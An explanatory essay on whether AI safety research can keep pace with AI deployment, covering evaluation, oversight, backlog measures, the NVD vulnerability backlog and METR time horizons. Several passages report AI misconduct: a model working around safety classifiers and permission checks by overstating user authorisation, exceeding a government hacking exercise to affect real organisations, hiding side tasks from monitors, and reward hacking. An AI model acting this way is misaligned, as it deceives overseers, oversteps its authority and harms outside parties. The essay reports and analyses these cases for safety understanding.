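# Can AI Safety Research Keep Pace with the Deployment of AI Systems?

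## What safety research, evaluation, oversight and deployment are

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to limit the harm they can do. Capability research is meant to make the same systems able to do more, and many companies do both. Deployment means putting a system to real work, for outside customers or inside the company that built it. Whether safety research can keep pace with deployment depends on how quickly researchers can find and fix problems in AI systems, compared with how fast companies release new ones, how widely people use them, and how much the systems do unsupervised.

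Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text, code or actions. Developers do not write this behaviour by hand, so they learn much of what a model can do and tends to do only by testing it after training.

### One model from training to everyday use

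The American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The model is a convenient example because Anthropic described most of the steps. Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns from text, in this case public internet pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant that is meant to follow a written statement of values, which Anthropic calls the model's constitution. Most work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend, happens during post-training. Company staff do this work with help from paid crowd workers, who choose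 between answers and try to provoke bad ones. Staff also check the training record for reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Engineers save snapshots of the model during training. They also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is.

A company can start using a model internally well before releasing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the successor model it announced had already helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Safety work at this stage is mostly oversight, which means watching a system in use with the power to stop or correct it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review before internal deployment,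 automated monitoring that examines activity afterwards, and measures that block an action. The blocking measures include sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers (smaller programs that screen what a model is doing).

Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic estimated that these and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. The percentage includes only cases the monitors could recognise.

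Evaluation, or testing what a model can do and how it behaves, overlaps with all of this. The Mythos 5.1 tests fall into seven areas, including cyberattack skills, alignment, and catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Anthropic's policy ties the results of the biological tests to decisions through two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new one.

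No single test settles either point. Experts worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long automated virology tasks, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. But reviewers also found order-of-magnitude errors and figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic decided to treat the model as having CB-1 abilities, with the corresponding protections, and concluded that it fell short of CB-2.

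That last step is a judgement, and outsiders dispute some of these judgements. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews each system card in detail in his newsletter. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) called the assessments in the successor's card "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers rise a little, and then somebody decides whether they have risen enough. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, including the one on CB-2, but rejects Anthropic's finding that the newer model had not crossed the threshold for automating research.

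Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself. Outside organisations did some of the rest, on terms they agreed with the company. The best documented of these outside evaluations is by METR, an independent evaluator that studies how far AI can carry out AI research. For its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1*, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and could see its written reasoning. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR signed off the final text. METR (2026) also published observations, dated 23 September, on an early snapshot of the next model, which was released on 9 November. An evaluator can therefore reach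 independent conclusions before a release and still depend on the developer for access, time and most of the evidence.

Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its own report in August, and it and Anthropic then investigated why the model had behaved this way. Incidents in cyber tests also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for the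 next model, Mythos 5.1.

Specialist firms and non-profit groups supply specific tests, such as the virology tasks. University researchers tend to do work that is less tied to a particular model release. They design benchmarks, develop methods for studying the internals of neural networks, and experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. Companies may not use their results in safety tests until months or years later, if they use them at all.

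The company decides whether and how to release a model, subject to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic, for example, released its September model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public, with classifiers that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in those fields, went only to vetted individuals and organisations. Safety work continues after release. Classifiers screen incoming requests, and outside researchers can earn a bounty for reporting ways round them. Company staff track attempts at misuse and respond when somebody finds a new way round the classifiers.

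### Alignment, evaluation and oversight are different jobs

Alignment work changes the model itself, while evaluation produces knowledge about the model without changing it. Oversight applies while the model is working, and can prevent harm even from a model that nobody has managed to align. The three can have different results, as the AISI exercise shows. The evaluation succeeded in that it revealed a serious alignment fault, which was that the model took steps nobody had authorised. Oversight of the test fell short, because the model's actions reached real organisations before anyone stopped them.

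Progress in one job does not automatically carry over to the others. A laboratory can double the number of tests it runs without learning how to fix the problems they reveal. A change in the model can also weaken oversight that used to be adequate. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, the same monitoring system provides less safety with the new model than with the old one, even if the budget and staff for safety work have not been cut.

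### Models, copies and agents

"The number of deployed systems" can mean at least three things, and they differ by orders of magnitude.

Counting models gives the smallest figure. A new model requires new training, which is slow and expensive, so each company releases only a few a year. Counting names would overstate even this figure, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and are therefore one model with two sets of safeguards.

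A copy is one running instance of a model's weights. Once training is over, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow without further training, and it does so to serve many customers at once. Because all copies have the same weights, evaluators who test the weights learn something about every copy, but any flaw they miss is also present in every copy.

An agent is a model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, running programs, browsing websites and sending messages, and use the results to decide what to do next. Anyone with access to a model can build an agent on it and choose its instructions, tools and permissions. Those choices largely determine the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it does between human checks. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a job. The number of agents can therefore multiply even when no company releases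 a new model.

A model's test results apply less well to agents built on it than to copies of it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 inside its own chat product, the product's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, although the weights were the same. A customer who writes different instructions, or connects the model to a company's payment system, has built a system that the developer's evaluators never tested. How much this matters depends on the risk. A test of the model will largely capture its knowledge of virology, which is stored in the weights. But whether an agent deletes the wrong database depends a good deal on the access people give it.

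### Where the question came from

The idea that the order of inventions matters, as well as their speed, is older than today's AI models. In *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) started from the premise that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent. Bans get broken, and with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For instance, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons spread, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before the machines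 themselves.

On this view, safety work has to be ready before the dangerous technology, but it does not have to match it in size or growth rate. Writers today apply the principle to AI by favouring safety research over capability research. Bostrom's paper instead listed superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human level, among the technologies especially worth promoting. Bostrom argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other risks.

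Legal scholars describe a similar problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, calls it "the pacing problem". Technologies develop faster and faster, while legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to revise old rules, and courts take years over a case. As a result, some risks fall under outdated law and others under no law at all. The two basic remedies are to slow the technology or speed up the legal system, and both have close counterparts in the debate about AI safety. Faster lawmaking would solve only part of the problem for frontier models, though, because the technical knowledge is itself incomplete. By contrast, a legislature that is late with a rule on genetic testing can usually learn from scientists what the rule should contain.

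In 2020, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere asked roughly this question on an online forum, about the relative speeds of progress in AI capabilities and AI safety. It interested a fairly small circle then, but by July 2026 industry leaders were raising it publicly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may need a way to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

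They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, a narrower request than a pause. They think these tools do not yet exist. The signatures are some evidence, because many signatories work on these systems and some run the companies that are racing to build them. But the statement includes no figures for how fast safety work is moving, and the signatories' attached comments are personal opinions. For example, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks to add significantly to the consequences of misuse and misalignment, and worried that "efforts to mitigate these risks may fail to keep up".

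## What it would mean to fall behind

Testing the warning in *Pacing the Frontier* would require regular measurements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and independent researchers could track as AI takes over more of the work of developing AI. Several of them concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide oversight, including staff, expertise and monitoring tools. A company may have that capacity and still leave a gap because it skips checks to save time or money.

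No single metric captures all of this, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together. For instance, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be a greater concern if defects in AI-written work were also rising. The same caution applies to safety research as a whole, because there are at least five ways to measure whether it is falling behind, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same situation.

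### Five measures

The easiest measure compares the yearly growth of safety capacity, meaning people multiplied by what each achieves, with the yearly growth of whatever the work has to cover, such as the number of deployed systems. Safety work is falling behind on this measure if its capacity grows more slowly. But growth rates leave out the starting size. If a job needs 100 people and has two, and a year later needs 150 and has six, staffing has tripled while the need has grown by half, yet the shortfall has widened from 98 people to 144. The measure can also wrongly show safety work falling behind, because the work may not need to grow as fast as deployment.

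Ratios such as safety researchers per deployed system, or checks completed per check needed, compare safety work with deployment. A declining ratio suggests that safety work is falling behind. If both numbers count the same thing, a ratio below 1 also means that some work is not getting done. The number of researchers per system can fall a long way without harm, though, if one piece of research protects many systems. The ratio of checks completed to checks needed is easier to interpret, but even an improvement from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves a tenth of each year's checks undone, adding to the backlog. This ratio also counts careless and thorough checks equally.

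The backlog is the number of systems that need a check and have not had one. It grows when systems that need checking arrive faster than checks are completed, and a backlog that keeps growing indicates falling behind. However, an organisation can shrink the backlog by changing which systems count as needing a check. The backlog can also grow for harmless reasons, such as many trivial cases arriving at once, and it omits any system that nobody has reported to the checkers.

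Delay is the time between the arrival of a new capability and the arrival of a safeguard that works. Bostrom's proposal to have vaccines ready before biological weapons spread amounts to a negative delay. Safety work is falling behind if the delay lengthens from one capability to the next, or if it exceeds the time someone would need to cause serious harm. Even a constant delay does more damage when deployment is growing. If the number of systems triples every year, it rises by 73% during a six-month delay. Averages of past delays also tend to be too low, because they leave out capabilities that still have no safeguard, however long ago those capabilities arrived.

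The remaining measure compares the level of safety needed by a given date, such as when AI systems are expected to be able to carry out AI research by themselves, with the level that current progress would reach by then. If the needed level is higher, safety work is falling behind, even if it is growing quickly and has no backlog. This measure comes closest to the worry about irreversible accidents, since a safeguard that arrives after one is of little use. It is also easy to get wrong, because both the date and the needed level are forecasts. Chan and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by tracking changes in the need for oversight without specifying its absolute level. They note that people differ over how much productivity or money they would give up for more oversight.

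### A condition for keeping pace

Suppose the safety work required is proportional to N^a, where N is the number of deployed systems and a is constant. If a = 1, every new system needs as much work as the last, so ten times as many systems need ten times the work. If a = 0.3, ten times as many systems need only about twice the work, because much of it carries over from one system to another. If a = 0, the same work covers any number of systems. If a is above 1, systems create extra work for each other, for example by interacting in ways that somebody has to check.

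Safety capacity is headcount multiplied by output per person. It keeps pace if:

growth in headcount + growth in output per person ≥ a × growth in N

All the rates here are continuous, meaning that each is the natural logarithm of the growth factor divided by the number of years. Continuous rates are convenient because they add when the underlying quantities multiply.

Suppose the number of safety researchers rises from 400 to 1,100 in three years, roughly in line with published estimates of the AI safety workforce. Its growth rate is then ln(1,100/400)/3, or 0.337 a year, and it doubles about every two years. Suppose also that N triples every year, which is an illustration and not an estimate of actual deployment growth. N's growth rate is then ln 3, or 1.099 a year, and it doubles every 7.6 months.

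With a = 1, required work grows at a rate of 1.099 a year, and headcount growth contributes 0.337 of that rate. Output per person has to make up the other 0.762 by rising about 2.1-fold every year, or nearly tenfold over the three years. With a = 0.5, output per person has to rise only 24% a year. With a = 0.3, required work grows at 0.330 a year, and headcount growth alone is just enough. The number of researchers per system would still fall by 90% in three years, so anyone looking only at that ratio would wrongly conclude that safety work was collapsing.

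The result therefore depends heavily on the value of a, which researchers disagree about. Output per person is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether AI tools raise productivity as much in safety teams as in other teams, and suggest that companies survey both.

Meeting the condition stops a shortfall from growing relative to the work required, but does not close an existing one. The formula also assumes that checking a given number of systems always takes the same amount of work. If each system becomes harder to check, as Anthropic suspected might be true of monitoring Mythos 5.1, capacity has to grow faster. With a = 0.3, capacity barely keeps pace, and a 1% yearly increase in difficulty would make it fall behind.

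### How a backlog builds up

The formula describes growth rates but not how much unfinished work piles up, which is easier to see in a queue. In a hypothetical example, a body can check 100 AI systems a month and checks them in the order they arrive. Arrivals grow by 10% every month from a starting rate of 80 a month, so 88 systems arrive in the first month, 97 in the second and 106 in the third, when arrivals pass capacity.

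| Month | Arrivals that month | Systems waiting at the end | Wait for a new arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 106 | 6 | a few days |
| 6 | 142 | 94 | about 1 month |
| 9 | 189 | 310 | about 3 months |
| 12 | 251 | 697 | about 7 months |

Halfway through the year the backlog looks manageable. Six months later about 700 systems are waiting, more than seven times as many as at midyear. In the first month the body still had time to spare, but arrivals were rising and capacity was flat, so comparing their growth rates would have revealed the problem two months before a backlog appeared. Doubling capacity to 200 checks a month at the end of the year would no longer stop the backlog growing, because 276 systems arrive the following month.

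Now suppose that the body increases its checks by 20% a month from then on, twice the growth rate of arrivals. It is catching up in growth rate, but it starts so far below the arrival rate that the backlog keeps growing for another ten months, nearly tripling to just under 2,000. Over the same period, the wait for a new arrival roughly halves, from about four months to a little over two.

### The US National Vulnerability Database

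The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware, has had a similar problem since 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs it. Each flaw first receives a CVE record, a numbered public entry issued through a separate programme, and the NVD copies the record within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score, the type of weakness, references and a list of affected products. NIST calls this step enrichment, and security teams rely on the results to decide what to repair first. The comparison with AI safety is imperfect, because the NVD has struggled mostly with volume and resources. Its analysts already know how to enrich a record, whereas AI researchers are still working out how to test for some risks.

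The trouble began with a loss of capacity, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Analysts had generally kept up until February 2024, when NIST's contract for their work lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST managers had known since July 2022 that the contractor would be ineligible for renewal. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which had supplied about half of the database's funding in the 2023 financial year, also ended its support. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 but did not have a fully trained team until November.

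NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. About 13,000 flaws were waiting at the start of June, and the inspectors calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 a month to meet the deadline, which implies about 3,250 from the backlog and 3,000 new arrivals. By the end of 2025 NIST had not processed more than 5,000 in any month. The inspectors estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300. Measuring how far NIST was from its target would therefore have shown as early as June that it would miss the deadline. By the end of 2025 the backlog had more than doubled, to over 27,000 flaws, and NIST had not set a new date.

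In 2025, NIST enriched only about seven flaws for every eight that arrived. NIST (2026) reported enriching nearly 42,000 that year, 45% more than in any earlier year, while Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the number of new flaws at 48,171. *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026), an analysis published by a company that sells its own enrichment data, puts the increase in enrichment over 2024 at 130%. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, doubling about every 2.7 years. Enrichment therefore grew much faster in 2025 than submissions typically had, but largely because NIST had enriched so few flaws in 2024.

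Counting enriched records also doesn't measure the quality of the enrichment. When the Office of Inspector General had pairs of its own specialists independently score 69 flaws, the two assessments were identical for only eight. NIST responded that its analysts have several months of training and that it double-checks every score. Still, the test suggests that severity scores depend a good deal on who assigns them.

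NIST's record on the most dangerous flaws, those that attackers are known to be using, looks worse when measured by delay than by backlog. CISA keeps a list of these flaws, and most federal civilian agencies must fix anything on it within two weeks. The inspectors examined 226 of them from February 2024 to December 2025 and found that NIST had enriched 34% late, by the inspectors' own standard of more than one weekday. NIST pointed out that its backlog contained no flaws from the list, because it had always put them first. Both statements can be true, since a flaw that is analyzed after a week counts as late but is no longer in the backlog.

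NIST and the inspectors also disagreed about what caused the backlog. The inspectors blamed a lack of strategic planning and slow decisions. For example, CISA began publishing its own enrichment data in May 2024, but NIST did not start using it until March 2025, and the two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work. NIST accepted all the recommendations, but its lawyers objected that the draft report had omitted budget cuts, legal duties and a surge in reported flaws that coincided with the spread of AI. The timing supports the inspectors' account of how the backlog began, because submissions had been growing for years without causing one. The growth in submissions better explains why NIST could not clear the backlog afterwards.

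### Arrivals and NIST's response in 2026

Arrivals then accelerated sharply. AI is "measurably changing" how quickly people discover flaws, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig's news report on that research, *Google* (2026), gives 5,045 disclosures for January and 10,740 for August. Steady growth between those months would be about 11% a month, close to the rate in the imaginary queue, and would double disclosures every 6.4 months.

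Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported that the number of CVEs for the year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU the next morning, compared with about 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Forecasts had been much lower, with the Office of Inspector General projecting in May that the 2026 total would pass 60,000 and a researcher at Cisco predicting about 70,000. If NIST had planned its staffing around those forecasts, it would have been well short of staff by November.

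Some of the new CVE records did not describe real flaws. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 records from a single online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fakes had still reached the government database. Most real flaws also matter little, since VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the total. But that share has stayed stable, according to Cornelißen, so the number of exploited flaws rises with the total. Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, Greig reports. The number of new records therefore overstates the work that matters, but that work is growing too.

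NIST had already stopped trying to enrich every flaw. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Under rules that took effect on 15 April, NIST gives priority to flaws that are on CISA's list, or in software that the federal government uses or defines as critical. It still lists the rest, but does not schedule them for enrichment. It also stopped routinely producing its own severity score for flaws that already had one. In terms of the growth condition, NIST had first raised its output and was now reducing the work it required of itself.

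The same change made the backlog hard to follow. NIST moved its unfinished records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and the large "Awaiting Analysis" category disappeared from its public dashboard. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, recorded 123,755 flaws in the new category on 15 April and 46,788 on 7 May, and asked where the other 76,967 had gone. NIST probably moved them to a category for records modified after enrichment, which Jericho had left out of the comparison. In April, NIST had announced that it would transfer older records, marked as deferred in 2025, to that category in batches over two weeks. If the transfers explain the drop, most of the missing flaws had already had some analysis, and the April figure greatly overstated the backlog. Either way, the change in the total is a poor measure of how much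 work analysts did in those three weeks.

The share of flaws analysed is more informative here. Of the 13,441 flaws published between 15 April and 15 June, Bos found that NIST had selected at most 8,342 for enrichment and analysed 6,759. That is 81% of the flaws it selected but only half of all those published. The median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to less than two in June, but this may overstate the recovery because the median leaves out the 1,583 selected flaws that were still waiting.

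NIST now hopes that AI will help its analysts do more. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool in development that uses AI to help enrich records. In the same document, NIST asks the public for ideas on modernising the database by 13 October 2026. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a session on 17 September about an enrichment process that uses AI agents, including early results from its use at the NVD. The gains would have to be considerable even under the new rules. If NIST still selects about 62% of new flaws for enrichment, as it did in the spring, it would have selected around 6,700 in August, more than it enriched in any month up to the end of 2025.

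## How fast AI deployment is growing

Nobody keeps a register of AI systems in use, so anyone estimating how fast deployment is growing has to combine partial measures, such as the number of people using a product or a company's revenue. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and they cover different periods.

### Users, revenue and volume of use

Some of the most detailed figures concern Codex, a tool for handing multi-step work to agents, which OpenAI launched for software developers in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed Codex usage records and found that active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, a doubling time of less than 2.6 months. The number of users grew fastest among people outside software development. All six authors worked for OpenAI as staff or contractors, so the analysis is not independent.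 Tibo Sottiaux, who runs Codex, has put the number of users at about 20 million, according to Xu Chao's *OpenAI高管预判*, a Chinese-language report on an interview.

Many of the people behind the fivefold rise in Codex users had probably used a chatbot before, so the number of people using AI need not have risen fivefold. Within OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced business use of ChatGPT, and Johnston and colleagues saw a similar shift in other organisations. This shift from chatbots to agents such as Codex still matters for safety, because an agent acts directly, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody uses it. OpenAI is merging Codex and ChatGPT, which will make Codex users harder to count separately.

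Anthropic's revenue, which covers its whole business, was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that rate it doubles every 5.6 months. Mowshowitz called this a slowdown and attributed it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its competitors' models. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reported on the prospectus for the company's share sale before it included third-quarter results. If the $16.3 billion is for the first half of 2026, revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, doubling about every 2.3 months.

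Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much AI is used because prices change. Sottiaux said that OpenAI had cut the cost of running one of its models by about 80%. If a company passes on such a saving in full, its customers get five times as much work for the same money, and revenue understates the growth in use. Revenue also excludes what an AI company's own staff do with its models.

Companies usually measure the volume of AI use in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. These numbers are unlikely to be typical of other workplaces, since few employers have as much reason to push their staff to use agents. But they show how quickly use per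 person can grow, which a count of users doesn't measure.

### Agents and new models

Public figures on the number of agents in use are scarce, apart from forecasts by companies that sell them. As a rough indication, more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. If that share holds for 20 million users, at least two million people do this. If the habit spreads, the number of agents will grow faster than the number of users.

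Between late November 2025 and 9 November 2026, Anthropic released at least nine separately named models: Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. That is about one every six weeks. Some are probably further-trained versions of others, so Anthropic may have trained far fewer from scratch.

The gap between successive versions has barely changed. Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1 after 2.3 months. OpenAI's version numbers exaggerate how much its releases have sped up. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, while versions 5.1 to 5.5 all followed within about a year. But OpenAI also released other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o1. These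 dates are too few and too inconsistent to estimate a doubling time for releases.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Codex users | First half of 2026 | More than 5-fold | Under 2.6 months |
| Output tokens, median OpenAI researcher | November 2025 to June 2026 | More than 50-fold | Under 1.3 months |
| Output tokens, median OpenAI legal employee | November 2025 to June 2026 | 13-fold | 1.9 months |
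| Anthropic revenue | First to second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5-fold | About 2.3 months |
| Anthropic revenue | Second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.45-fold | 5.6 months |

In the earlier worked example of keeping pace, the number of deployed systems triples every year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. Every rate in the table is faster. But the table covers only two companies in an exceptional year, and new products often grow quickly from a small base, so these rates probably overstate growth across the industry.

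### How METR measures time horizon

None of these figures shows how much the systems can do unsupervised. The best-known measure of that is time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR proposed in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for most of 2026 had about 230 tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Each has a clear goal, and a program can check the result. One task, which takes about eight hours, is to speed up software for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.

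METR then pays people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

METR then connects the model to software tools so that it can work as an agent, and has it attempt each task several times, usually six or eight. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Staff look for reward hacking and rescore any attempt that passed by cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

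Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and METR chooses h and β to match the model's results as closely as possible. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 1.2 hours, 50% of those that take 12 hours and 30% of those that take 48 hours. A model with a 12-hour time horizon can therefore still fail one time in five on tasks that take a person little more than an hour. METR repeats the calculation for each model, plots the horizons against release dates, and fits a trend to get the doubling time.

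The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, though readers often assume an agent has a 50% chance of success on each one. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

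### The November 2026 update

Bloom and colleagues originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By then, the best models could manage tasks of about an hour. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, calculated from METR's newer data that the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 was about 3.5 months. It predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for success, and could not continue at the same rate.

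METR's latest update shows no sign of such a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 would alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the one-hour and 27-hour figures are not strictly comparable.

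A single estimate of a model's time horizon proves little. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to 12 in March after correcting a calculation error. Even 12 hours was more than double Opus 4.5's five hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, although it was again measured on different tasks.

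At the current pace, the time horizon grows by about 60% in the roughly ten weeks between model versions. Each new version an evaluator receives is therefore noticeably more capable than the last, even if releases do not become more frequent.

### Objections to the measure

Some critics reject the results altogether, including Witkin, who argues in *Against the METR graph* that they have too many serious flaws to support meaningful conclusions. One criticism is that the tasks differ from real work. An agent doing them does not have to deal with other people or agents, rarely has to economise, and can usually recover from a mistake, and its surroundings change only when it changes them. Bloom and colleagues listed these differences themselves. They also scored the tasks for messiness, meaning how closely they resemble difficult real work, and none of the models they tested succeeded on more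 than 30% of the messier half.

METR accepts much of this. It describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the overall quality of their work than when a program scores it. METR says it never meant the measure to cover all jobs. It has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ widely. The November update added more open-ended tasks, and the models were weaker at the ones that need judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

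Using tasks with checkable answers may also affect the measured growth rate. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check whether an answer is right, and METR can score such tasks most easily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress, including time horizon, and found a clear acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. A doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore good evidence about progress on well-defined software tasks, but progress elsewhere may be slower.

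Witkin's other main criticism concerns how METR measured human completion times. The original study had only about three successful attempts per task, by people METR had recruited mostly through its professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors on some problems from METR's own code. METR agrees that its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours.

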